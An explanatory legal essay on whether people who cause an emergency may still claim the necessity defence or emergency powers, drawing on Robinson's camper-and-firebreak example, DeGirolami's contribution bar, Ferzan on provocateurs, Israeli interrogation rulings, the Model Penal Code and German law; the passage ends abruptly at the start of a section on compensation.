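# Self-created emergencies: may those who cause a threat claim necessity or emergency powers?

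## Necessity, emergency powers and emergencies the claimant helped create

A self-created emergency is one to which the party invoking an exception to the ordinary rules contributed, whether on purpose, carelessly or without fault. Criminal law, international law and many constitutions contain exceptions for emergencies. For example, a hiker lost in a snowstorm may break into a cabin, and a government may impose a curfew during a riot. The usual justification is that obeying the rule would do more harm than breaking it. The case is harder when the hiker set out despite a storm warning, or when the government's own police started the riot. The danger is just as real, and the people who need protection may have had no part in causing it. But the exception goes to the party whose conduct made it necessary, and a party that can create emergencies could, in principle, use them to exempt itself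 from the rules. The same problem arises when a government's policies fed a financial crisis, or when a company builds a dangerous technology and then asks for leeway to contain it.

The exception takes two legal forms. The necessity defence is a claim, judged after the act, that breaking a rule was the only way to prevent a greater harm. An emergency power is legal authority, granted in advance, to act outside ordinary limits while an emergency lasts.

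### The elements of necessity

*Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense* (Robinson 1985) illustrates the necessity defence with a person who saves a town from fire by destroying one house. American lawyers also call the defence "choice of evils" or "lesser evils". Its wording varies between legal systems, but its core requirements are fairly stable. The danger must be grave and imminent, there must be no lawful alternative, and the act must cause less harm than it prevents.

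Israel's Penal Law sets this out in more detail. In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), Justice Yosef Elron read five cumulative conditions into it. The act must be immediately necessary, and the danger must be real. The threatened injury must be severe, and must be to someone's life, freedom, bodily welfare or property. The person must have had no alternative, and the act must be proportionate to the harm expected. The plea fails if any one of these conditions is not met. The person who pulls down the house therefore cannot rely on it if a fire engine was already at the corner, or if the house was full of people and the fire threatened only a barn. States have a parallel plea in international law, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) summarises as covering a breach that is the sole means of protecting an essential interest from grave and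 imminent peril.

Imminence is the element most open to interpretation. Israeli judges have required the need to act, rather than the danger, to be imminent, so a bomb due to explode in several weeks can qualify if the explosion is certain and nothing else will prevent it. A 1999 directive from Israel's Attorney General added that the longer the gap between the act and the expected harm, the heavier the burden of showing that the act could not wait.

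None of the five conditions concerns where the danger came from, but its source mattered in older English law. DeGirolami (2009), in *Culpability in Creating the Choice of Evils*, traces a traditional rule that the necessity had to come from God or nature, which excluded dangers that people created. Most jurisdictions have since dropped that rule, though a few American states keep it. The most similar modern rule is the contribution bar, which denies the exception to a party that contributed to the emergency.

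### Justification and excuse

A person who pleads a justification claims that the act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances. A person who pleads an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but claims that he should not be blamed for it. In Robinson's terms, justified conduct meets the definition of an offence but produces a benefit that outweighs the harm, while excused conduct does net harm, but the person is not responsible for it because of a disability or coercion. Necessity normally counts as a justification and duress as an excuse, although DeGirolami notes some disagreement about duress. The standard case of duress is a clerk who opens the vault because a robber is holding a gun to his daughter's head.

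Whether a defence is a justification or an excuse also affects other people. A justification applies to the act itself, so a neighbour who helps pull down the house is justified too, and the law does not ordinarily allow anyone to resist the act by force. Because an excuse is personal to the terrified clerk, the bank may lawfully stop him, and a colleague who out of greed helps him cannot share his defence.

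Earlier fault also bears on justification and excuse differently. If justification depends only on the balance of harms from the moment of the act, a person's carelessness last week cannot alter it, because the fire will burn the same number of houses whoever started it. Whether justification should depend on that alone is one of the main points in dispute. With an excuse, the difficulty is that someone who was helpless at the decisive moment may have had every chance, an hour before, to avoid becoming so.

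### A defence is not a power

Officials have sometimes tried to use the necessity defence as a source of legal authority. Israel's General Security Service (GSS), the agency responsible for fighting terrorism, questioned suspects under internal directives that allowed "moderate" physical pressure where this seemed immediately necessary to save lives. Interrogators shook suspects violently by the upper body. They also used the "Shabach" position, in which a suspect sat for long periods tied to a low, tilted chair with a sack over his head and loud music playing. No statute authorised these methods. The state relied on the necessity defence and on the case of the ticking bomb, where only the suspect knows the location of a bomb that will kill many people. It argued that an investigator who used force in that case would commit no crime, that society should therefore encourage the act, and that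 his superiors could tell him in advance when to do it.

In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), President Aharon Barak, writing for the Court, was prepared to assume that an investigator on trial could plead necessity in a ticking-bomb case, but he held that the agency could not issue directives on the strength of that plea. Necessity, in his account, concerns an individual who improvises in response to an unpredictable event, and the court that later judges him looks at one act and its immediate consequences. Administrative authority rests on general criteria, set in advance for situations that officials expect to recur. Barak also argued that under the rule of law an infringement of human rights needs a basis in statute, which the lifting of criminal liability in a particular case does not provide. If the state wanted its investigators to have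 such powers, the legislature would have to enact them within constitutional limits. The Court took no position on whether it should.

Under the ruling, the necessity defence gives an official no authority to act, but he can still use it to escape punishment for an act wholly outside his powers. The state had also treated whether an act was right on the day and whether it could be done again as a single question. The ruling separates the two, so even if an act was right on one occasion, that does not give anyone standing permission to repeat it.

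Justice Yaakov Kedmi agreed that the directives were unlawful, but he could not accept that a state facing a real ticking bomb had no authority to act. He based that authority on the state's basic obligation to defend its existence and its citizens' lives, without relying on a statute. He proposed suspending the judgment for a year, during which the GSS could use exceptional methods in ticking-bomb cases if the Attorney General explicitly approved. No other judge joined the proposal.

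Later events in Israel show that a defence can come close to being a power in practice. The Court had said that the Attorney General could set guidelines for himself on when to forgo prosecution, and he published them within two months. The agency then wrote internal guidelines that let interrogators consult senior officers during an interrogation. The petitioners in *Tbeish*, one of whom had been questioned in 2012 by undisclosed "special means", argued that this amounted to permission in advance. The state answered that senior officers could not authorise anything and could only give their opinion that the situation required such means immediately. The Supreme Court of Israel also accepted in that case that a finding of necessity could close a complaint before any criminal investigation began. An interrogator who knows the Attorney General's criteria and has a superior's opinion is quite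 different from the improvising individual Barak described.

When claimants helped create the emergency, necessity and emergency powers differ mainly in when their role is considered. A court hears a plea of necessity after the events, so it can consider how the danger arose and give that whatever weight the law allows. The holder of an emergency power acts first, and unless the law granting the power provides for an earlier check, who caused the emergency may be considered only after the measures have taken effect.

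### The camper and the firebreak

Robinson works through the problem with the example of a man whose camper has a defective muffler that starts a forest fire. As the fire moves towards a town, he burns someone else's field to create a firebreak, and the prosecutor charges him with arson for burning the field.

Driving the camper is the first act, the earlier conduct that created or increased the threat. Burning the field is the second act, the later rule-breaking response to it. On its own, the second act is an ordinary case of necessity, and a passing stranger who burned the same field would have the defence. The driver burns the field deliberately, so if he loses the defence, he is guilty of an intentional crime, even if his only earlier fault was failing to repair his muffler.

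The driver's fault in the first act can vary widely. If a mechanic had checked the muffler the day before and no sensible driver would have suspected it, he caused the fire without fault. He was negligent if he failed to notice a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed. He was reckless if he knew that the muffler threw sparks and that the forest was dry, and drove on regardless. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American criminal statutes, ranks knowledge above recklessness, and he acted knowingly if he was practically certain that he would start a fire.

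Purpose is at the top of the scale. Here the man lights the forest fire himself, and the muffler plays no part. One such man burns the forest out of malice, sees that the town is in danger, and repents. Another wants his enemy's farm destroyed, and lights the fire because it will make the farm the obvious place for a firebreak. Robinson calls this second man the "grand schemer". He creates a manufactured emergency, meaning one caused on purpose in order to use the exception. The repentant arsonist also created his emergency on purpose, but he wasn't thinking of the exception when he lit the fire.

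The scale is harder to apply than it looks, because a person can be at fault about one event in a chain but not about another. Robinson distinguishes several things the driver might be negligent about: having a defective muffler, its throwing a spark, the spark's starting a forest fire, the fire's threatening a town, and its doing so in conditions that would justify burning a field. A driver who knew that the muffler was broken, but thought it would only make noise, could be reckless about the muffler and blameless about the emergency. Calling him "a reckless driver" doesn't specify which of these he was reckless about, so a rule that depends on fault has to say which event the fault must concern.

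### What "should not license" can mean

The phrase "self-created emergency" has at least three meanings. Many people would agree that those who create an emergency should not be allowed to break the rules because of it, but they may be agreeing to different things.

It can mean that the second act is forbidden. If the driver burns the field, he commits arson, and the farmer may stop him. Taken literally, this reading leaves the town without a firebreak whenever nobody else is there to make one.

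It can also mean that the second act is permitted but the person who does it remains liable. The driver may burn the field, and perhaps ought to, but he could then be punished for starting the forest fire, have to compensate the farmer, or both.

Or it can mean that the second act is permitted only if someone else authorises it. The driver may light the firebreak once a fire officer who had no part in starting the fire has assessed the situation and told him to. The objection is that he should not be the judge of his own emergency. This requirement is most compelling for governments and large organisations, which usually have time to ask and a body to ask. A cabinet whose police provoked a riot might impose a curfew only with the consent of parliament or a court. A man alone on a forest road as the fire approaches may have nobody to ask.

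Four views on self-created emergencies use these meanings differently. The first is that whoever creates a threat loses the exception. DeGirolami defends this as a rebuttable presumption against people who were at least reckless. The second, Robinson's, is that the response can be right even though the person who made it is responsible for having caused the need for it. The third is that the danger to the public matters more than who caused it, so anyone who can avert the harm may do so. The fourth is that exceptional measures may be available, but whoever created the threat must not be the one to declare the emergency.

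## The view that whoever creates a threat loses the exception

The case for a contribution bar starts from an old legal maxim that no one may profit from his own wrong. In the textbook example, a court will not let an heir inherit under the will of a man he murdered. Criminal defences can be abused in the same way. In *Prior fault and contrived criminal defences*, Jahangir, Child and Crombag describe a woman who wants a man dead, so she hands him a knife, goads him until he lashes out, and shoots him. A court that looked only at the moment of the shooting would find that she acted in self-defence. Jahangir and colleagues regard it as reasonably settled that she cannot plead self-defence under English law, but they find no clear statement of the reason.

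The maxim fits her well, because she wanted the exception and did wrong to get it. It fits much less well with Robinson's driver, whose camper set the forest alight. The necessity defence would spare him a conviction for burning the field, but he would have had no reason to burn it without the forest fire, so the defence leaves him no better off than if he had stayed at home. The townspeople profit from the firebreak. Defenders of the bar need more than the maxim to deny him the exception too.

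### Bacon's rule

Francis Bacon stated an early version of the bar in 1596. His maxims on the common law gave a person in necessity a privilege against private rights, but excluded *necessitas culpabilis*, a necessity that the person had brought on himself through some fault. The privilege did cover a necessity that came from "a stranger", and a tenant did not have to answer for a house that invading enemies had knocked down. Bacon's text is therefore looser than the rule DeGirolami connects with the privilege, which required necessity to come from God or nature.

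Lawyers could have had either of two reasons for insisting that the emergency come from God or nature. One is that nobody can resist a storm, so it is unfair to punish people for what a storm forces them to do. This argument from compulsion does not support excluding people who contributed to the emergency, since a fire compels the man who lit it as much as it compels a passer-by. It also does not fit most cases of necessity, in which someone weighs two courses of action and chooses one. The other reason is that a man may well be to blame for a fire he lit, whereas nobody is to blame for lightning. After the rule ended, this concern with blame survived as a separate limit on the defence.

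Early writers disagreed about whether people who were at fault for their own predicament could claim the exception. Hobbes held that a captive who obeys the enemy commits no crime, provided he was captured through no fault of his own. The Swiss jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui thought such a condition too strict. He wrote that a man should not be left to starve because he squandered his money, and that people owe compassion even to those who helped to cause their own misery.

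### The American statutes

American states disagree about how far a person must have contributed to an emergency before losing the defence. Colorado has had one of the strictest rules. Its statute allowed the defence only where the situation arose "through no conduct of the actor", a phrase that does not mention fault. Read literally, it excludes both the driver whose mechanic had passed the muffler the day before and a man who breaks the speed limit to get his pregnant wife to hospital, an example that the drafters of the Model Penal Code used against rules of this kind. A sensible court might read a fault requirement into the statute, but Robinson replies that this only confirms the criticism, because the statute should already have included one.

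DeGirolami surveyed the other states as the law stood in 2009. California required the defendant to prove that he had not substantially contributed to the emergency, again regardless of fault. Wisconsin still limited the defence to the pressure of natural physical forces, so a stranger who burned a field to stop an arsonist's fire could not have used it there. The most common rule was New York's, under which the emergency must have arisen "through no fault of the actor". Delaware, Illinois and Missouri had similar statutes. Under this rule a driver keeps the defence if the muffler had just been checked, but loses it for carelessly putting off the repair.

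Courts can still read "fault" very broadly. In *Stodghill v. State* (2005), a man and his girlfriend had been drinking when she began to show seizure-like symptoms. He drove her towards a hospital, and the police arrested him for drunk driving. The Mississippi Supreme Court rejected his plea of necessity on other grounds, but it remarked that a requirement of no fault, which Mississippi lacked, would bar the defence where careless or excessive drinking had caused the emergency. DeGirolami objects that the man's drinking had not caused her symptoms. Getting drunk is also not a crime. The court seems to have treated any discreditable conduct in the background as fault.

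Arizona's narrower, more precise rule denied the defence to someone who intentionally, knowingly or recklessly put himself in a situation where he would probably have to commit the offence. Six more states followed the Model Penal Code, which compares the defendant's fault in creating the emergency with the fault that the charged offence requires. Many states had never addressed the question. Among those that had, none allowed the defence to a person who had created the emergency on purpose. DeGirolami concedes that this agreement proves nothing by itself. He treats it as an intuition that needs an explanation, and he thinks courts and legislatures have never given one.

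### Joe, Jane and the argument from desert

DeGirolami adapted his main example from an appeal he argued for the prosecution in Massachusetts. Joe and Jane return to his home after a night of heavy drinking. Jane says Joe broke a beer bottle, lunged at her with it and stabbed her in the head. She says he often lunged at her with sharp objects because he enjoyed frightening her. Joe says he bumped into her by accident and she hit her head on a glass table. Either way, she is bleeding badly. Joe presses on the wound, cannot find a phone and gets no help from a neighbour, so he drives her to hospital while drunk. Prosecutors charge him with assault and battery and with drunk driving. His only defence to the drunk-driving charge is necessity.

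If only the balance of harms counts, it doesn't matter whether Joe stabbed Jane, because either way she needed a hospital and he got her there. DeGirolami thinks most people would still want to know whether he had stabbed her before calling the drive justified, and he tries to show that they are right.

He begins with the meaning of "justified." To call an act justified is to approve of it, which goes further than finding that it did no net harm. Approval comes in degrees and depends on what happened before the act. Suppose Al refuses to speak to Bruce, who has betrayed a confidence. Al's coldness is understandable if the betrayal cost him his savings, but less so if Bruce was retaliating for a terrible wrong Al had done him. The criminal law rightly ignores most such distinctions, since it should not enforce forgiveness or gratitude. But it cannot ignore fault, because its purpose is to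 judge fault. A man who stabs someone and then drives her to hospital has not earned the approval that a blameless rescuer has, and a court that calls both drives justified overlooks the man's fault, the fact that matters most to criminal law.

This argument leads to a narrower bar than New York's. The bar applies only if the person's earlier conduct was a crime committed purposely, knowingly or recklessly. Carelessness is not enough, because a careless person has not consciously chosen to do wrong. The crime must also have directly caused the emergency, which for DeGirolami means that the emergency would not have arisen without the crime, and that the link between them is not so remote or accidental that it would be unjust to count it.

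Robinson had asked which event in the chain the fault must concern, and DeGirolami answers that it need only concern the earlier crime. Joe did not stab Jane in order to drive drunk, and he may never have thought of driving, but if he stabbed her on purpose, DeGirolami treats him as having created the emergency on purpose. DeGirolami defends this by objecting to Arizona's rule. Under that rule, a man who carefully plans a murder could keep the defence because he has no reason to expect that he will have to rush his victim to hospital, while a more reckless attacker who could foresee this would lose it.

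Even so, DeGirolami does not want an absolute bar. He proposes a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court assumes that the defendant culpably created the emergency unless he points to some evidence against the bar. He has three ways to do so:

- he did not purposely, knowingly or recklessly engage in criminal conduct that directly caused the emergency;
- his criminal conduct, though purposeful, knowing or reckless, did not directly cause it;
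- the evil that he avoided clearly and substantially outweighed the evil that he chose.

Some evidence on any one of these points rebuts the presumption. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the act was not justified.

If the jury believes Joe, he was at most negligent and has the defence. If it believes Jane, he must rely on the third ground, and DeGirolami accepts that he might well succeed, because Jane urgently needed treatment. So Joe may be acquitted under the proposal, even though DeGirolami uses his case to argue for a bar. In practice, the proposal treats Joe's fault more as a factor to weigh against him than as a bar. That factor would decide the case if Jane's wound had been less dangerous, so that the risk Joe created on the road came close to the risk he removed. Joe would then fail where a blameless driver might just succeed.

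The argument's weakest point is that Joe can be convicted of assault and battery for stabbing Jane. That conviction can give him what he deserves, and it is not obvious why the same fault should count again when the jury considers the drive. DeGirolami answers that the drive was never a separate, innocent episode, since Joe's own crime had made it necessary. This is persuasive if calling an act "justified" praises the person who does it, but much less so if it only means that the law permits the act.

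### Provocateurs

Barring people who create a threat from claiming an exception is easier to justify in cases of self-defence. In *Provocateurs*, the legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan discusses an example from a Washington judge. A white supremacist arrives at the funeral of an African-American civil rights leader, where hundreds of mourners are gathered, and shouts racial insults but makes no threats. When some of the mourners rush at him, he draws a concealed gun and kills several of them, then pleads self-defence. Most people think he should not be allowed that defence, and in most American states he would probably lose it.

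It is hard to explain why. If he had attacked the mourners, they could lawfully have fought back, and he would have had no right to resist their lawful force. But insults do not entitle anyone to attack, so the mourners are also in the wrong. He seems to have lost his right to defend himself against an unlawful attack.

Ferzan argues that people can change their rights against one another by what they do. An owner who gives away a car loses his claim to it. Similarly, someone who knowingly and without justification creates a risk that another person will attack him loses his complaint against that attack, and with it his right to fight back. This does not permit the attack. Both people are wrongdoers, and the law can punish the attacker while denying the provocateur a claim of self-defence.

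Ferzan argues that a provocateur forfeits the right of self-defence only if he is aware that he might provoke an attack, so a foreigner who uses a racial slur without understanding it keeps the right. Even then, the provocateur loses it only against the kind of reprisal he foresaw. The risk must also be unjustified. Otherwise a bully could take away a neighbour's right of self-defence by threatening to shoot her if she left her house, and a woman would lose hers by dressing in a way she knew might attract a rapist. Ferzan does not fully explain which risks are justified, and this gap matters because people often have to act in ways they know will anger someone violent.

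English courts have drawn these lines less consistently. In *Rashford* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that a man who starts a fight may still defend himself if the other person's response is far out of proportion to what he did. Jahangir and colleagues note that this leaves his position unclear if he foresaw the excessive response. The rule for duress is much harsher. In *Hasan* (2005), the House of Lords held that a person who voluntarily associates with criminals cannot plead duress if he ought to have foreseen that they might coerce him, even if he never thought of it. Baroness Hale dissented in favour of a narrower rule. Ferzan's reasons for requiring awareness also count against *Hasan*, because the decision denies the defence to people who did not know they were running the risk.

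The hardest case for a theory of forfeiture is the person who provokes an attack in order to kill the attacker. In the film *Death Wish*, Charles Bronson's character walks the streets and rides the subway at night, posing as an easy victim so that he can shoot the muggers who attack him. DeGirolami's definitions, which depend on an earlier crime, would not obviously cover him, because riding the subway is lawful. Ferzan's account also has difficulty with him. Under that account, he forfeits his right to self-defence only if the risk he creates is unjustified, and he can argue that it is justified. The argument is that a person may apply for a job as an executioner because he wants to kill people lawfully, and Bronson's character also plans only lawful killings, since each mugger will attack him first and he may kill in self-defence. If he may count the later killing as justified when he sets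 out, then he does nothing wrong by setting out and forfeits nothing.

Ferzan accepts that the later act can sometimes justify the earlier one. She denies that it does so here, because the person claiming self-defence aims to use it as cover for punishing criminals, which only the state may do. She compares him to police officers who entrap a suspect by deliberately arranging his circumstances to bring out the worst in him. The entrapment may not excuse the suspect's crime, but a private citizen has no authority to arrange such circumstances in order to judge the result.

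This answers *Death Wish* but somewhat weakens the theory. The reason Bronson's character may not shoot comes from the rule of law, and Ferzan concedes that it weakens where the state does not function. It also fits vigilantes better than ordinary murderers. She discusses the hired gunman in *Shane*, who insults a homesteader until the homesteader reaches for his gun, then shoots him. The gunman isn't interested in punishing anyone. He is condemned because he manoeuvred a man into doing wrong in order to exploit it, which is close to the old maxim about profiting from one's own wrong.

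Ferzan also refuses to extend forfeiture to necessity. Larry Alexander thinks even provocateurs keep their right to self-defence, but he and Ferzan agree that people who endanger others should still protect them. If Iago provokes Othello into attacking Desdemona and can still stop him, he must do so, and a man who recklessly starts a fire that threatens a town should burn a field to make a firebreak. Self-defence and necessity differ mainly in who suffers when the law removes the exception. A provocateur who may not fight back bears the consequences himself, whereas the town bears them if the man who started the fire may not light a firebreak.

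### Cohen's kidnapper

In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) explains what is wrong when someone appeals to a danger of his own making. His example is a kidnapper who argues to a child's parents that children should be with their parents, that they will not get their child back unless they pay, and that they should therefore pay. Both premises are true, and the parents may well decide to pay. But the second premise is true only because the kidnapper makes it true. He speaks of his own decision as if it were a fact to which everyone, himself included, must adjust.

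Cohen was criticising an argument about tax. His lectures (Tanner Lectures, 2024) open with the British budget of March 1988, in which Nigel Lawson cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 per cent. *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, sets out the argument as Cohen imagines highly paid managers making it to the poor. The managers say that policy should make the worst-off people better off. If the top rate returns to 60 per cent, they will work less and the poor will be worse off, so the rate should stay at 40 per cent. An economist could comfortably give a minister this argument as advice. But when the managers make it to the poor, the poor can ask them why they would work less, and the managers, if they are honest, must answer that they would choose to.

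Cohen calls this the interpersonal test. It asks whether an argument serves as a justification whoever offers it and whoever hears it. An argument can be sound and still fail this test, because soundness depends only on whether the premises are true and the conclusion follows. A police negotiator who tells the parents that they will not see their child unless they pay is giving them information and perhaps good advice. A kidnapper who says the same thing is making a threat. He owes them an explanation of why the second premise is true, and he has none he could decently give. *Justice for we but not for me* (2009), another Crooked Timber post, explains the difference in terms of prudence and justice. Paying a ransom, or even making a policy of it, may be prudent, but nobody has to agree that the payment is just, and the kidnapper cannot claim that justice requires it.

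The test gives defenders of a contribution bar a better account of what a person loses by creating an emergency. He may be right about both the danger and the remedy, but he lacks the standing to present the remedy as something others owe him.

The test gives a milder result for the driver. If he tells the farmer that the town will burn unless the field does, and the farmer asks why the forest is on fire, the driver has to admit that his muffler started it. He can apologise and offer to pay for the crop, but nothing he decides now will put the fire out. The kidnapper, by contrast, could send the child home tonight, and the managers could go on working as hard at the higher rate. Cohen's objection is strongest against people who still control the threat they are citing, and much weaker once they no longer do. It also doesn't settle what the listener should do. The parents may pay, and the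 farmer may let his field burn, without conceding that the other side had any right to ask.

### Must the driver let the town burn?

A criminal court cannot leave the matter open in that way, because it has to convict or acquit. If it convicts the driver of arson for lighting the firebreak, it appears to tell him that he should have stood and watched. DeGirolami takes this objection seriously, because the law would likewise seem to punish Joe for choosing to save Jane. One might defend the bar as a deterrent, but DeGirolami thinks deterrence is too weak a reason to outweigh society's interest in the rescue.

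One reply is that the objection applies only to the crudest version of the bar. Colorado's wording would take the defence from a blameless driver, and New York's would take it from a merely careless one. Both would keep it under DeGirolami's rule, and even a criminally reckless driver could argue that a town clearly and substantially outweighs a field. This meets the original objection, but only by lifting the bar when the stakes are high, so the bar has real effect only when the harms are closer in size. If the fire threatens a few barns and the firebreak will cost the farmer most of his crop, a reckless driver can't know whether a jury will find the margin clear enough, and so some rescues with a real but modest benefit will not happen.

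Another reply is that the driver is no safer legally if he stands and watches. American law can impose a duty to act on a person who has created a grave danger, and DeGirolami notes that Joe might have faced a further charge if he had let Jane die. The driver therefore has a reason to light the firebreak even without a defence, so the bar need not tempt him to do nothing. The reply is much weaker as an argument about fairness, because the law could then require him to prevent the harm and punish him for using the only means of doing so. Ferzan raises this difficulty against DeGirolami. She grants that a person who clears up his own mess may deserve no praise, so there may be some reason not to call him "justified". But he has to do it, so he must have a defence.

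Defenders could say instead that the bar applies only in court afterwards, and that the driver should burn the field and accept his conviction. This is hard to maintain because the farmer has to give way only to someone whose act is justified. If recklessness about a muffler removes the driver's justification, the farmer may hold him off with a shotgun while the fire reaches the town, although he would have to stand aside for a stranger trying to do the same thing. DeGirolami accepts that two people can do the same thing and only one of them may be justified. If Joe's friend Fred had arrived after the stabbing and driven Jane to hospital just as drunk as Joe, Fred would have the stronger claim to the defence. A jury can draw that distinction months later, with evidence about who did what, but the farmer would have to draw it on the spot, with no way of knowing what the driver had known about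 his muffler.

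## The view that the response can be right while its author answers for the threat

If the driver's past had no bearing on whether the field may be burned, the farmer would not need to know about the muffler. Anyone could then light the firebreak, including the driver who started the fire, and a court would separately judge his fault for what he did earlier. Larry Alexander (2013), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, thinks this settles the whole subject, which he calls a theoretical "non-problem". He thinks the puzzle arises only because people ask a single question about conduct at two different times.

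His main example is Alice, who despises Ben and wants to flood his farm. The farm and a town both lie downriver from a dam. Alice stands next to a valve that can divert the river onto the farm, and breaches the dam with remote-controlled dynamite. If she leaves the valve alone, the water will flood the town and kill people. She diverts it onto Ben's farm, as she had planned. When prosecutors charge her with malicious destruction of property, she pleads necessity.

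Alexander thinks Alice did the right thing at the valve. Flooding the farm was the lesser evil, the law should have allowed it, and since she had put the town in danger, she arguably had a duty to do it. But he would still convict her, because when she set off the dynamite, she purposely created a threat to Ben's farm without justification. The farm flooded as a result, as she intended, and it makes no difference that this depended on a later, justified act.

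He applies the same reasoning to people who have an excuse for the later act or no control over it. Molly wants to kill her cabin mate on a ship but cannot bring herself to stab her, so she stands on the far side of the cabin, holds out a knife, and waits for a wave to throw her across the room. She has no control over her movement once the ship pitches, but she is plainly a murderer. Frank wants Frida dead but fears a conviction, so he goes to gangsters who also want her dead, hoping they will threaten to kill him unless he kills her, and they do. Duress would excuse the killing if a court considered it alone, but Frank had already begun his plan to kill her when he went to the gangsters.

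Unlike Molly, who does nothing at the decisive moment, Alice makes a choice, and lawyers often treat a free choice as breaking the link between an earlier act and a later harm. But it would be odd to let Alice benefit from that rule, because she breached the dam knowing what she would have to choose next.

### Robinson's theory

Robinson had reached much the same conclusion in 1985 and turned it into a draft statute. Under the draft, a person who causes the need for a justified act does not lose the justification. But he commits an offence if he has the state of mind that the offence requires when he brings about the circumstances that justify an otherwise criminal act, and he then does the act himself or leads someone else to do it. The court punishes him for bringing about the circumstances, according to his state of mind at that time about the eventual harm.

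The fault must therefore concern the event charged. To be guilty of burning the field, the driver must have been at fault about burning it. Recklessness about the muffler or the forest is not enough.

A driver whose mechanic had passed the muffler therefore commits no offence. If the driver should have realised that his trip might lead to a field being burned, he is guilty at most of negligently destroying property, where the state has such an offence. If he was careless about the forest but had no reason to think of firebreaks, he answers only for burning the forest, which some states punish when it is criminally negligent. A driver who knew of a substantial risk that a field would have to burn is guilty of recklessly destroying it, and one who was practically certain that it would is guilty of any offence that requires knowledge. The grand schemer, who lit the forest fire so that his enemy's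 farm would burn, is guilty of intentionally burning the farm.

The repentant arsonist shows how far this view departs from the contribution bar. He is guilty of arson for deliberately burning the forest. His liability for the field depends on what he foresaw when he set that fire, and if he never thought about the town, he may have been no more than negligent about the field. DeGirolami would presume that he had no defence to burning the field, because his deliberate crime caused the emergency.

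Under Robinson's rule, it also doesn't matter who carries out the second act. Suppose the grand schemer stays at home and firefighters burn his enemy's farm to save the town. A contribution bar would not affect him, because he has burned no farm and needs no defence. Robinson would still convict him of burning it. He compares the schemer to someone who tricks an innocent person into committing a crime. The law already treats the trickster as the criminal. Colorado had a similar statute for murder. It applied to anyone who lied under oath to have an innocent person executed, although the executioner acted lawfully.

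The rule also leaves the grand schemer with a reason to save the town once the forest is burning, because making the firebreak is not a further crime and he may be liable for the deaths if the town burns.

Robinson and Alexander disagree about whether it matters that the harm actually occurs. Alexander argues in *Culpably Creating the Conditions of Justified Acts* (2021) that a person's culpability depends only on what she believed, when she acted, about the likely harm and any reasons that might justify it. On his view, Alice would be just as culpable if Ben's farm stayed dry. Robinson would convict a person of the full offence only if the harm occurred, and of an attempt if it did not.

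### The Model Penal Code

The Model Penal Code reaches nearly the same result in a different way. *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022) explains that under the Code's necessity defence, the judge or jury, not the defendant, decides which harm was greater. Section 3.02(2) limits the defence for people who helped to create the situation. Someone who was negligent in creating it cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only negligence, and someone who was reckless cannot use it against a charge that requires only recklessness.

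A driver who was negligent about the fire therefore keeps his defence to a charge of deliberately burning the field, but loses it if prosecutors charge him with burning the field negligently. The drafters wanted to avoid convicting people of intentional crimes because of earlier carelessness. Alexander thinks they got it nearly right. But unlike Robinson, the drafters withdrew the defence from the second act, and they referred only to fault in bringing about "the situation", without specifying whether the fault must concern the muffler, the forest or the field.

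Robinson's most striking objection is that section 3.02(2) does not mention people who create the situation knowingly or on purpose. Read literally, it lets an arsonist keep the defence in every prosecution, while a careless driver loses it in some. Robinson is not convinced by the reply that a person who acts on purpose is also at least reckless, although another section of the Code does treat proof of purpose as enough wherever an offence requires recklessness or negligence. If the drafters had been relying on that section, they could have written "negligent" without adding "reckless". They also evidently knew how to deal with purpose when they wanted to, since their rule on self-defence expressly covers a person who provokes an attack on purpose.

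Commentators have found two ways around the problem. Wayne LaFave's treatise on criminal law matches the earlier fault to the charge at every level, so a person who intentionally brings about the situation may be guilty of an intentional crime. DeGirolami accepts this reading, under which the grand schemer is guilty of arson for burning the farm. Stanley Yeo reads the section to mean that a person who creates the situation on purpose loses the defence only if the charge is one of recklessness or negligence. LaFave's result is more sensible, but the section does not contain his rule, and a defendant could fairly object to a court filling a gap in a criminal statute at his expense. Yeo's reading is closer to the text, but it would let the grand schemer escape with a lesser crime than the one he planned, unless a separate rule such as Robinson's also punished him for lighting the forest.

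Few American courts have had to choose between them. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any necessity defence, and describes the Code's version as bad law almost everywhere. Even the states that copied section 3.02(2) have not always followed it. Arkansas adopted the wording, but DeGirolami notes that its Supreme Court held in 1979 that a defendant who created the situation could not rely on the defence at all.

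### Justification and excuse in German law

German law takes an intermediate position by treating justification and excuse differently. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code covers justification. As translated in *Necessity*, a University of Nottingham page, it applies to a person who averts an imminent danger to life, limb, freedom, honour, property or another legal interest when there is no other way to avert it. The protected interest must substantially outweigh the one harmed, and the act must be an adequate means of protection.

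The section does not mention who caused the danger, but it requires courts to weigh the conflicting interests. It tells them to consider, in particular, the interests affected and the degree of danger, which leaves room for other factors. German commentators generally accept that a person who was at fault for the danger can still be justified and that his fault may count against him in the weighing, but they disagree about how much.

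Counting fault would rarely change the result for the driver, because a town outweighs a field by so much, but it could decide the case if the fire threatened only a few barns. The reason to count fault is also stronger when people are protecting their own interests. A court might give less weight to a man's property if he carelessly endangered it, but the driver's carelessness is no reason to give less weight to the townspeople's lives.

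Section 35 excuses a person who acts to save himself, a relative or someone close to him from an imminent danger to life, limb or freedom, though the act remains unlawful. The excuse does not apply if he could reasonably have been expected to accept the danger, for example because he caused it himself or had a special legal duty to face it. Suppose a man carelessly sinks a boat and then pushes another passenger off the only floating plank, and the passenger drowns. Section 34 does not justify this, because one life does not substantially outweigh another. He would normally have no excuse under section 35 either, although the court may reduce his sentence.

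Both sections can apply whether the danger came from nature or from a person. According to *Duress by threats in German law*, this is why the code has no separate rule on duress by threats, and scholars still dispute how to classify such cases. It matters more who bears the loss when a court refuses to apply each section. The town may burn if the driver may not rely on section 34, whereas if the man in the water, who sank the boat, may not rely on section 35, the loss falls mainly on him.

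### Rescue and compensation

A justified response does not end its author's obligations. He may still be liable for it afterwards, even if he had no choice but to respond.

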